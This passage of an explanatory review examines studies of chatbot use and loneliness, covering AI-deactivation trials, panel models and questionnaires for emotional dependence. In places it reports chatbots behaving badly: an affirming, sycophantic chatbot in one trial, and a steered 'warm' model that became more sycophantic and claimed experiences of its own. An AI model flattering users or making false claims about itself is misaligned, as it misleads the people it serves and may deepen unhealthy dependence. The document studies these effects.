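The average difference in time spent socialising between the groups wasn't significant, although the abstract describes the increase as significant. The gap did widen day by day, and that trend was very unlikely to be chance. It would be expected if people needed time to find other ways of doing things. Participants didn't detectably work longer hours to make up for losing AI, though the study didn't measure how much work they got done.

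There is little reason to think the benefit grew, even though the later estimate, 0.16, is larger. Only 442 people answered the follow-up, and the margins of error around the two estimates overlap heavily.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a colleague

Zhao and colleagues explain their results by displacement. AI could replace time with people by filling an evening, as television does. They also propose a form of displacement more specific to AI, in which people take practical questions to a chatbot and miss the conversations that asking another person would have led to. Someone who wants a recipe might once have phoned their mother, and someone stuck on a report might have asked the person at the next desk.

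Some participants described turning to people for things they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking family members for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the written answers from the fourteen-day group mentioned this. More (18.8%) described seeking out interaction in general, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Around 42% reported better social interactions, and about as many reported little or no change. People don't always notice why their days have changed, so the explanation could still be right, but the low figure only weakly supports it.

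The researchers also estimated how much of the fall in loneliness came from changes in social life one week into the trial. In separate calculations, they attributed 0.025 SD to more time spent socialising and 0.054 SD to greater satisfaction with it. These estimates have the same weakness as De Freitas and colleagues' figure for feeling heard, because someone who happened to have a good week might have both socialised more and felt less lonely afterwards.

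The effect of stopping on loneliness did not depend on how many hours a day people had used AI. If AI mainly used up time that people would have spent with others, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. That fits the idea that people lose the habit of asking others over years, but those who signed up early may differ from later users in many other ways.

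Other trials give mixed evidence on whether chatbots displace time with people. The French participants saw less of their friends when they talked to AI, but Guingrich and Graziano found no such change in social health. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 participants discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those whose chatbot affirmed their views rated their satisfaction with real-life interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral chatbot, but they didn't spend detectably less time with others.

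A chatbot could therefore make human company less satisfying without reducing the amount of it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a machine raises what people expect from their friends. But their study compared two chatbots, so it can't rule out displacement. If talking to any chatbot takes up time that people would have spent with friends, both groups lost that time, and comparing them wouldn't show the loss.

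### How well the deactivation result holds up

The p-value for loneliness implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The true effect could be close to nothing. The estimate may also be too large for a less obvious reason. Given this study's margin of error, an effect had to reach roughly 0.09 SD to count as significant:

smallest significant estimate ≈ 1.96 × standard error ≈ 1.96 × 0.045 ≈ 0.09 SD

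If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the study would have either missed it or reported it as nearly twice its size. Only a larger trial can show whether this happened.

Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and the daily questions about whom they had met gave them a fair idea of what the researchers were interested in. Anyone who believes that technology isolates people might therefore have reported feeling more connected. The evidence for this bias is mixed. Participants without AI did not report a better emotional state or greater general wellbeing, as they might well have done to please the researchers. But two weeks after the trial, they reported using AI much less than the control group did (by 0.43 SD for time), while the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. They may have cut down on other assistants, which those records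 don't cover, or they may have underreported their use because they felt they had become more restrained.

The fourteen-day group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives at the follow-up, though not at the end of the trial. This could be a delayed benefit of living without AI, but it could equally be pride in completing a difficult challenge. The money could also have contributed, since they had earned a bonus of up to $80, compared with $5.71 for the control group.

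The difference in pay probably affected who stayed, too. About 26% of the control group had dropped out by the final survey, compared with 14% of the group without AI. If the control participants who left were the busy and sociable ones, the control group would look lonelier than it was. The researchers corrected for observed differences between people who stayed and people who left, and got similar estimates, but they couldn't correct for differences their surveys missed.

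Participants who broke the rules bias the estimate in the opposite direction. About 19% of those who finished in the fourteen-day group used AI at some point during the ban, so the effect of complete abstinence may be somewhat larger than 0.10 SD. OpenAI helped fund participants' payments but had no role in the study, and the findings are not favorable to its product.

People who stop using AI for two weeks may also behave differently from people who never started. The break is a novelty, so they may approach colleagues with an enthusiasm that would fade by the third month, and they can explain an unusual request by saying they are in a study.

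### Earlier trials of giving up social media

Zhao and colleagues took their method, including the short break for the control group, from research on social media. They cite trials by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which people who deactivated social media spent more time on offline social activities and reported better wellbeing. Giving up AI also increased contact with other people, but it had no detectable effect on mood or general wellbeing.

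One possible reason is that social media affects mood directly, through arguments, bad news and pictures of other people's holidays, whereas getting help with a spreadsheet doesn't. But the AI trial may have been too small to detect an effect. Two weeks after it ended, general wellbeing was 0.065 SD higher in the group that had gone without AI, with a margin of error of about 0.13. That result is easily consistent with an improvement as large as the fall in loneliness.

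The two kinds of trial also differ in how other people's continued use affects participants. Someone who leaves Facebook loses an easy way to reach the friends who stay, while someone who gives up ChatGPT can turn to colleagues who still have it and can answer quickly. If a whole office gave up AI, everyone would have more questions and less time to answer them, though the people being asked might enjoy the company as well. An experiment that removes AI from scattered individuals can't measure either effect.

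### What defenders of chatbots can reply

An average near zero can hide people who benefit. If a chatbot lowered loneliness by 0.4 SD for a fifth of its users and raised it by 0.1 SD for the rest, the average effect would be exactly zero:

0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0

Luettgau and colleagues looked for hidden harm of this kind. About 6% to 8% of people had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, whether they had received personal advice or talked about hobbies. The similar rates are reassuring about a single conversation with a filtered chatbot, but they provide little evidence about people who confide in one every night.

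Random assignment also gives chatbots to many people who don't want them. A painkiller would look useless if researchers tested it on people without pain, and Petrova notes that most of the students in Li and Dunn's trial weren't severely lonely at the start. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) makes a related argument from a 28-day trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT every day about personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. But people who choose to confide in a chatbot differ from those who don't, so a fair test would find people who want AI support, give it to a random half of them, and offer the others something else.

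The deactivation study paid $40 a week, which was probably too little to recruit the people with the most to lose, such as those who rely on a chatbot for company in the evening. Its results apply to people who use AI mostly for work and can manage without it.

Dunn herself thinks that companion chatbots might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and became less lonely. The decline alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, but older people living alone are a more relevant group than students with many potential friends around them.

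For those students, texting a classmate was the better option, and a university could pair up its first-years cheaply without any AI. A housebound widow has no classmate to text, so the journal is the more realistic comparison for her. The students who talked to Sam felt better after a chat than the journal writers did after writing, but were no less lonely at the end of two weeks.

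## Whether heavy use causes loneliness or loneliness causes heavy use

Several studies have found that people who spend more time with chatbots are lonelier than people who spend less. A trial that gives everyone the same daily task can't explain this pattern, because the pattern comes from people choosing how much to use chatbots.

Heavy use may cause loneliness by replacing time with other people or by leading users to brood. Louis Fréget, who worked on the French trial, suggested to Osmonbekov that brooding over an AI conversation may make people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone.

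Loneliness could just as plausibly cause heavy use. Someone with nobody to talk to in the evening has more reason to open a chatbot. Psychologists call this kind of substitution social compensation. If so, cutting down on chatbot use wouldn't make that person less lonely.

Something else could also cause both loneliness and heavy use. A person who moves to a new city for work loses daily contact with friends and has a lot of unfamiliar tasks to ask a chatbot about. Loneliness and use would then rise together without either affecting the other.

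Both explanations could be true, because lonely people could turn to chatbots, become lonelier as a result, and then use them even more. But someone wondering whether to use a chatbot less needs to know how much of the correlation comes from heavy use causing loneliness.

### Which heavy users are worse off

The correlation depends on what people use the chatbot for. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. Participants reported how large a part the chatbots played in their daily lives, how much they disclosed to them, and their main reason for using them. They also answered six questions about their wellbeing, including one on loneliness.

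Overall, more intensive users reported higher wellbeing. The 11.8% who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than the rest, and the gap was wider among intensive users and among those who disclosed more. Adding up the published coefficients gives the change in wellbeing that went with one standard deviation more of each:

| Main reason for use | More intensive use | More self-disclosure |
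|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 | 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 |
| Anything else | +0.30 | +0.08 |

Intensive companionship users had about the same wellbeing as light ones. The wellbeing gap between companionship users and other users widened with intensity because the other users were better off when they used the chatbot intensively. However, companionship users who disclosed more about themselves did have lower wellbeing.

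Both patterns depend on only about 130 people. When the researchers instead counted anyone who described a chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner" (about half the sample), neither pattern was statistically significant.

Opening up to another person usually goes with feeling better, but opening up to a chatbot went with feeling worse. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, the researchers suspect this is partly because a chatbot can't confide anything in return. Zhang and colleagues also raise a simpler explanation, that unhappy people have more painful things to disclose. Among the conversations that some participants shared, 60.8% of the high-disclosure ones involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts, while low-disclosure ones were more often about things like philosophy. The distress probably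 came before the disclosure in many of these cases, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether disclosing it to a chatbot then made it better or worse.

Some surveys find the opposite correlation. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties. But the users who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which users of AI companions had higher wellbeing, most clearly among those who were very lonely.

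Closeness to a chatbot may also be only weakly related to loneliness. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt an intimate bond with it. The groups differed greatly in how much care and belonging they felt from the AI, but only slightly in loneliness.

In France, the research centre Crédoc found that people who seek emotional support from AI had more active social lives than average but still felt lonely. This does not fit well with a simple displacement explanation, in which chatbots make people lonely by keeping them at home.

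### What the OpenAI and MIT trial randomised

The best-known evidence about heavy use comes from a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They assigned 981 adults to nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of talking to ChatGPT and three kinds of conversation. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice, or spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. They could talk about anything, or they received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

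The researchers measured four outcomes. The last column below gives the regression coefficient for daily time with the chatbot, after adjusting for each person's starting score:

| Outcome | Scale | Average at the start | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with other people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 (after one week) | +0.10 |
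| Problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 (after one week) | +0.04 |

In the revised version of the study, the assigned conditions made no significant difference to these four outcomes. People who chose to talk for longer did worse on all of them, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The second result comes from a randomised trial, but participants chose how long to talk, so it is still only a correlation.

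Adjusting for starting scores shows that heavier users ended up lonelier than people who had been equally lonely at the start, so their initial loneliness isn't the whole explanation. But a break-up in the second week could lead someone to talk to the chatbot for longer in the third and be lonelier in the fourth, even if the chatbot had no effect. Lasting traits could matter too, since people who form strong attachments or tend to avoid their own emotions were also lonelier at the end and may talk for longer.

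Use in the trial was also fairly light, even among the heaviest users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion.

### Two ways to use the lottery

The trial provides some evidence about the effect of time spent, although the researchers didn't design it to. People assigned the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to type, and the random assignment caused that difference. If extra minutes made people lonelier, the voice group should have ended up lonelier, but it wasn't detectably so. This is a weak test, because the groups differed by less than two minutes a day and the voice might have had a separate benefit that hid the harm.

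The first version of the study, from March 2025, compared the randomly assigned groups after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. It found that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. That adjustment can mislead, since voice affects how long people use the chatbot. Suppose only people who badly want company type for six minutes a day, while almost anyone will chat to a pleasant voice for that long. Among people who use the chatbot for six minutes, the typists will then be lonelier than the voice users, even if neither mode affects loneliness. Comparing the assigned groups without adjusting for time avoids this problem.

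Because the study had no group without a chatbot, we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused the overall fall in loneliness or the slight fall in socialising. The heavier users may also have been going through a bad month, in which case they might have been even lonelier without ChatGPT.

### The cross-lagged panel model

To work out what comes first in a panel study, researchers usually turn to the cross-lagged panel model, which has two equations:

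loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + error

use now = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + error

The terms a and c capture the tendency of lonely people to stay lonely and of heavy users to remain heavy users. The term b corresponds to the first explanation. If b is positive, then of two people who were equally lonely in January, the heavier user tends to be lonelier in May. The term d corresponds to the second explanation, in which lonelier people go on to use chatbots more.

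The trouble is that both b and d can be positive when neither effect exists. Imagine that everyone has a fixed level of shyness, which raises their loneliness and their chatbot use by the same amount in every survey. Random ups and downs, as large as the differences in shyness, account for the rest. Loneliness and use have no effect on each other. If shyness and the random part each have a variance of 1, every score has a variance of 2, and any two scores from the same person have a covariance of 1. The model then has to satisfy:

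2a + b = 1

a + 2b = 1

The solution is a = b = 1/3, and by the same reasoning c = d = 1/3. If only shyness mattered, a researcher would still find that use and loneliness predict each other equally strongly. This happens because a single loneliness score is an imperfect measure of how shy someone is, and their chatbot use provides more information about it.

A newer version of the model, with what statisticians call random intercepts, deals with this by splitting each score in two:

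score = the person's usual level + how far above or below it they are now

It then applies the two equations only to the second part. In the invented example that part is random, so b and d become zero. The older model tests whether heavy users become lonelier than light users do. The newer one tests whether Anna is lonelier than usual after using a chatbot more than usual, which is more relevant to anyone considering a change in their own habits.

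The newer model needs at least three surveys, and even then it sometimes fails. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports a study with three surveys, but the software couldn't find a solution for the newer model. In the older model, students who felt more supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey in one of the two intervals. But they also became more socially anxious, and anxious students later became lonelier. Without the newer model, it's hard to know how much of this reflects differences between kinds of students.

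Even a successful within-person model can't rule out causes that change over time. Someone who loses a job may use a chatbot more that week to write applications, then gradually become lonely as former colleagues stop calling. Earlier use would predict later loneliness, but the job loss would have caused both.

Surveys can also miss an effect if they are too far apart. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither predicted the other after six or twelve months. Each may affect the other within days and the effect may then fade, or something else may change both at once. Surveys months apart can't distinguish between these explanations, and surveys of chatbot use could have the same problem.

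### A year of surveys in four countries

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for twelve months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

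The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and with a broader measure of social connection. The two gave different answers:

| Measure | Feeling worse predicts more chatbot use later | More chatbot use predicts feeling worse later |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

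The study is therefore better evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely. The single question may detect recent changes that the broader, more stable measure misses. Or the link may be due to chance, since testing two measures in two directions made a false positive more likely. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

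They also asked about major life events, which allows a partial test of the third explanation. People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more. None of the other events, such as moving or becoming a parent, led to more chatbot use either. These events are therefore unlikely to explain the correlation. The test could still have missed a burst of use in the first few weeks after a break-up, and it doesn't cover slower changes such as worsening depression.

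Only 979 people completed all four surveys. If those who became very lonely were more likely to stop answering, the study would have lost track of many of the people most relevant to its question.

### A year with companion characters

*Living with AI Companions* (September 2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, has a stronger conclusion in its subtitle, that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less human contact. Leaving out background factors such as age, the researchers' main model is:

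later use = a × earlier use + error

later wellbeing = r × earlier wellbeing + b × later use + c × earlier use + error

Earlier use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing (for intensity of use, c = −0.03, p = 0.51). The conclusion depends on b, the link between later use and later wellbeing, which were measured in the same questionnaire. If someone became unhappy during the year and spent more time on Character.AI as a result, their low wellbeing would appear in the model as an effect of sustained use.

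The first equation also lacks a term for earlier wellbeing, so the model can't estimate whether unhappy users go on to use chatbots more. It estimates only the effect of chatbot use on later wellbeing. A full cross-lagged model would estimate both effects and compare them to see which is stronger.

The evidence on human contact also can't show which came first. People who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between use and wellbeing of about −0.02. But the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. People who already saw few friends may have been the ones who kept using the site.

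People who used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for whether companionship had been their main reason initially. This is harder to explain by saying that lonely people seek out companions. Some users may get into the habit of using the site for company. That wouldn't necessarily make them lonelier, but it would mean that a person's original reason for signing up is a poor guide to how they end up using the site.

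Another problem is that 63% of participants didn't answer the second survey. Most of them had left the recruitment website, which may have little to do with chatbots, but people who did answer had tended to be unhappier and to use chatbots less at the start than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this as far as their data allowed.

### Changing use, and changing loneliness

Researchers could settle much of the argument by changing how much people use chatbots and measuring whether their loneliness changes. For example, they could recruit people who want an AI companion but have never had one, and randomly assign them to get it now or in six months. The three-week trial by Guingrich and Graziano was too small and short to show much about habits that take months to form.

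Even when a lottery decides who gets access, people still choose how much they use it. To learn about heavy use, researchers would need to recruit heavy users and cap the daily time of a random half. If heavy use makes people lonely, the capped group should become less lonely. If loneliness drives the use, the cap should leave them just as lonely or make them feel worse. Researchers would also have to track use of other apps, because someone who runs out of time on one chatbot can open another.

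The closest existing evidence is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation study, heavy users gained no more from stopping than light users did, which counts against the idea that heavy use causes loneliness. But Fréget and colleagues made people lonelier by assigning them daily personal conversations with AI, so the idea can't be dismissed, at least for people who are told to confide in AI.

The French trial could also help measure how much of the correlation comes from selection. Fréget and colleagues planned to measure the correlation between AI use and loneliness in the same sample before the lottery. Suppose people who already confided in AI every day were 0.4 SD lonelier than those who never did, while assigning daily conversations raised loneliness by 0.05 SD. Most of the original gap would then probably come from who chooses to confide in AI. The comparison would be rough, since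 confiding in AI for two years may have effects that a month of assigned conversations can't produce.

Testing whether loneliness causes heavy use requires changing how lonely people are. In the trial that paired first-year students to text each other, loneliness fell among the pairs. If the researchers had also recorded how much all the students used chatbots in their own time, a drop in use among the paired students would have been good evidence that loneliness drives use. Researchers could cheaply add this measurement to a trial of almost any remedy for loneliness.

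When a trial isn't possible, researchers can study sudden changes in access instead. If a company barred everyone under 18 from its companion chatbot overnight, researchers could compare 17-year-olds who lost it with 18-year-olds who kept it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Answers in the first few weeks might mostly reflect distress at losing a companion, so the researchers would need to keep surveying both groups for several months. An outage of a few hours is too short to change how lonely people generally are, but researchers could use it to see whether people who can't reach their chatbot phone a friend or just wait for it to come back.

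## How emotional dependence on chatbots is defined and measured

Suppose a chatbot goes down for an evening. One user is annoyed because she has a report to finish, another misses his nightly chat about the day, and a third becomes too distressed to sleep. Only the third shows clear signs of harm, but all three may have sent the same number of messages that week, and all three might agree that they feel upset when they can't use AI.

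### Use, reliance, attachment and dependence

Frequent use refers only to how long people use a chatbot or how many messages they send. Reliance means leaving a task or decision to the chatbot. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) point out in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* that researchers on reliance mostly study whether people accept a machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An accountant who has AI check every spreadsheet relies on it heavily, but that may be good practice.

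Attachment is an emotional bond with a chatbot, which can include feeling understood by it and wanting to come back to it. Emotional dependence is attachment marked by distress when the chatbot is unavailable, a strong wish to return to it, or reliance on it to manage feelings. Researchers disagree about which of these a person must have to count as dependent. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* also considers whether people keep control over their use. It notes that the same amount of use can be casual enjoyment for one person and a central way of coping for another.

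Emotional dependence becomes harmful when it damages other parts of a person's life, such as sleep, work or friendships. Many people depend emotionally on a spouse without anyone calling it a problem. Chatbot use can also be harmful without emotional attachment, since someone could lose sleep every night to a chatbot they feel nothing for.

### Where researchers draw the line

Many researchers borrow their criteria for dependence from addiction. Suh and colleagues trace these criteria from diagnoses of substance and behavioural disorders to scales for gaming, internet and smartphone use, and then to chatbots. The usual signs are constant thoughts about the activity, distress when it is unavailable, a need for more of it, loss of control over time spent, worse functioning, loss of interest in other things, and use of the activity to escape a bad mood.

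Some of these signs are harder to interpret for a chatbot than for a drug. Someone who uses ChatGPT more every month may have found new uses for it. People may hide a companion chatbot from their family because they expect to be laughed at. Distress at losing a companion chatbot may be closer to missing a friend than to withdrawal.

Critics worry that researchers will label ordinary enthusiasm or affection as illness. Suh and colleagues cite Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, who warned before ChatGPT existed against treating frequent use of a technology as a problem when people still control their use and function well. They also cite Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, who in 2025 questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" and asked for clear evidence of impaired control, distress and damage to daily life.

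Someone who talks to a chatbot every night, would grieve if it vanished, and otherwise lives well can score high on a questionnaire that adds up symptoms of dependence. Critics of these questionnaires would want to know how the habit has harmed that person. Supporters and critics agree that someone who keeps trying to stop, fails, and is losing their job is dependent.

Other researchers start from human relationships instead of addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes six studies of psychological and emotional dependence based on very different theories. One applied a theory of love to ChatGPT, treating dependence as the result of intimacy, passion and commitment. Another linked dependence to low self-esteem, social anxiety and escapism. Two studies of "dependence" can therefore measure different things.

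### What the questionnaires ask

The existing questionnaires reflect these different starting points:

| Questionnaire | Items | Where it comes from | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Addiction criteria | Preoccupation, lost sleep, hiding use, relief of anxiety |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Research on problematic internet use, and interviews | Loss of control, withdrawal, changing one's mood, negative effects |
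| AI Dependence Scale | 5 | A smartphone addiction scale | "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence" |
| AIDep-22 | 22 | Work on students' overreliance on AI | "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" |
| Emotional dependence on language models | 5 | Scales for dependence on people and rapport with robots | Emotional reliance, need and connection |

In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the 20-item questionnaire for Chinese college students. The item about feeling anxious and upset, from *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*, doesn't distinguish missing a companion from worrying about an essay due tomorrow.

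The AIDep-22, described in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, has separate parts for emotional dependence, handing over tasks, asking for answers before thinking, and loss of control. The total score combines them, so a student who delegates all her coursework to AI could appear quite dependent on it without any emotional tie.

Researchers often adapt scales for adolescents from questions about people. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapts items on craving from a scale for close relationships, replacing the romantic partner with AI. Five experts judged whether the new items were relevant and clear. Fang and colleagues also used a scale of affective dependence, and their trial found more dependence among people who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer.

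Developers of these questionnaires usually begin validation by checking whether the items agree with one another. The standard statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as people answer the items more alike. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* reports an alpha of 0.948 for its five items among 1,622 adolescents. With k items of similar spread and an average correlation of r between them:

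alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For five items and an alpha of 0.948, the average correlation between items is about 0.78, so the items are nearly the same question repeated five times. This consistency does not show that the scale measures dependence, because a scale measuring fondness could be equally consistent.

Researchers also check whether high scorers are more distressed. In the sample used to develop the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, they were, which suggests that the scale measures more than frequent use. But one of its items is about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, and people who rarely feel anxious have little reason to agree with it, so some of the correlation comes from how the scale is written.

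Even if a scale's items agree with one another and its scores correlate with distress, researchers still don't know the score at which dependence becomes a problem. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses another scale, which has eight items and no clinical cut-off. A researcher could use it to compare students with one another, but would have to invent a threshold to say what percentage are dependent.

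### A year-long study of problematic use

Suh and colleagues used an adapted version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale to look for early signs of problematic use. In August 2024, at the end of a five-week experiment, participants reported their motives for using AI. A year later, 114 of them completed ten items such as "I become fully absorbed when using AI conversational agents", rating each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

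The average score was 1.62. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3, and nobody averaged 4 or more. The study therefore mostly compares people with few problems to one another. Those who dropped out before the follow-up were more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so the remaining group was probably even healthier.

The scoring illustrates the critics' concern. A contented enthusiast might strongly agree (5) with five of the items: constantly thinking about AI, opening it without planning to, spending more time with it, becoming absorbed, and turning to it when anxious. She might strongly disagree (1) that she has lost sleep, put off tasks, lost interest in other activities, continued despite problems or hidden her use. Her average score would be (5 × 5 + 5 × 1) ÷ 10 = 3, at least as high as about 94% of participants' scores.

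Suh and colleagues also left out two of the original items because another scale in the same survey covered similar topics. But those items, on anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and on failed attempts to cut down, are among the best at distinguishing addiction from enthusiasm.

Stronger motives for using AI in 2024 predicted higher scores in 2025. This was true of practical motives, such as finding information, as well as relieving loneliness and escaping stress. People who had reported any social or escape motive scored about half a point higher than those who had reported none.

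Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). Suh and colleagues conclude that risk lies in a "drift" towards emotional use, but they asked about emotional use only in 2025, so they couldn't observe a drift. They also measured problematic use only in 2025, so they can't rule out that some participants already had the same problems in 2024.

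In the original experiment, some participants were assigned to use AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while others carried on as normal. A year later, the first group scored 1.68 on problematic use and the second scored 1.52, a difference well within what chance could produce. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest lasting effect, but a large one is unlikely.

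### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a different idea from addiction research, that people can keep wanting something they no longer much like. A smoker may crave a cigarette that brings little pleasure. Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, so researchers have to measure them separately to notice when they don't.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. In a second trial, 1,506 others had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned how friendly each person's chatbot was, whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

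To control friendliness, the researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. They found a pattern of activity that distinguishes warm, relationship-seeking replies from cold, formal ones, and added a set amount of it:

adjusted activity = usual activity + λ × relationship-seeking pattern

The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth using five values of λ, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). At the warm end, the chatbot showed more humour and simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them during a conversation. In tests with requests such as "act more like a tool", chatbots following written instructions changed their manner by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the model adjusted with λ changed by less than 0.25.

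Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after every conversation, and answered questions about attachment once a week. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones:

| Measure | Warm minus cold (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had finished | +6.0 |
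| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, the warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4 points. People grew a little tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Sadness at the end of the week, however, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and slightly faster in warmer settings. The faster growth adds up to about 3 points over the month, so the case that liking and wanting diverged depends on a fairly small change.

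A moderately warm setting (λ = 0.5) produced the most engagement and attachment, while the warmest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model rate the warmth of 100 commercial and open models, and the typical 2025 release was about as warm as λ = 0.28. Many people may therefore already be using chatbots close to the setting that had the most effect.

Using a warm chatbot for a month didn't detectably change emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. The differences were 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Moods were slightly better after talking to a warm chatbot, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people in the single-session trial,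 so the personal conversations may have failed to provide a benefit more than they caused direct harm. This last comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

Warmth may not be the only cause of the attachment. The adjustment also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users, and some people may have become attached to it for that reason.

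### Whether sadness at the end of a chat is a sign of dependence

Kirk and colleagues' main measure of wanting is agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". A person might agree with it for the same reason they are sorry to finish a novel. Much of the rise also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access and the study was ending.

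The average sadness rating across all participants is another reason for caution. It was above 40 out of 100, even though they were ordinary adults and many had spent the month discussing policy with a chatbot designed to be cold. If agreeing with this statement indicated harmful dependence, a few minutes a day with a formal chatbot would have to cause it in many people, which seems unlikely.

The statement predicts behaviour. At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or stay to say goodbye. 44% stayed, although it took time and earned no extra pay. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left. Sadder participants also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future.

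People who had used the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye to it as people who had used it once, which supports the idea that some bond had formed, though some may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. The finding doesn't distinguish a harmful bond from a pleasant one, and people who used the coldest chatbot also said goodbye fairly often.

Kirk and colleagues describe 23% of participants as showing signals of dependency because their sadness rose over the month while their liking fell. Changes of any size counted, so the group could include someone whose sadness went from 20 to 22 and whose liking went from 60 to 59. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many people became dependent.

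The comparison between settings is more useful. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more fitted the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference between people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot and people who discussed policy with a cold one was one in 11, or about 9 percentage points.

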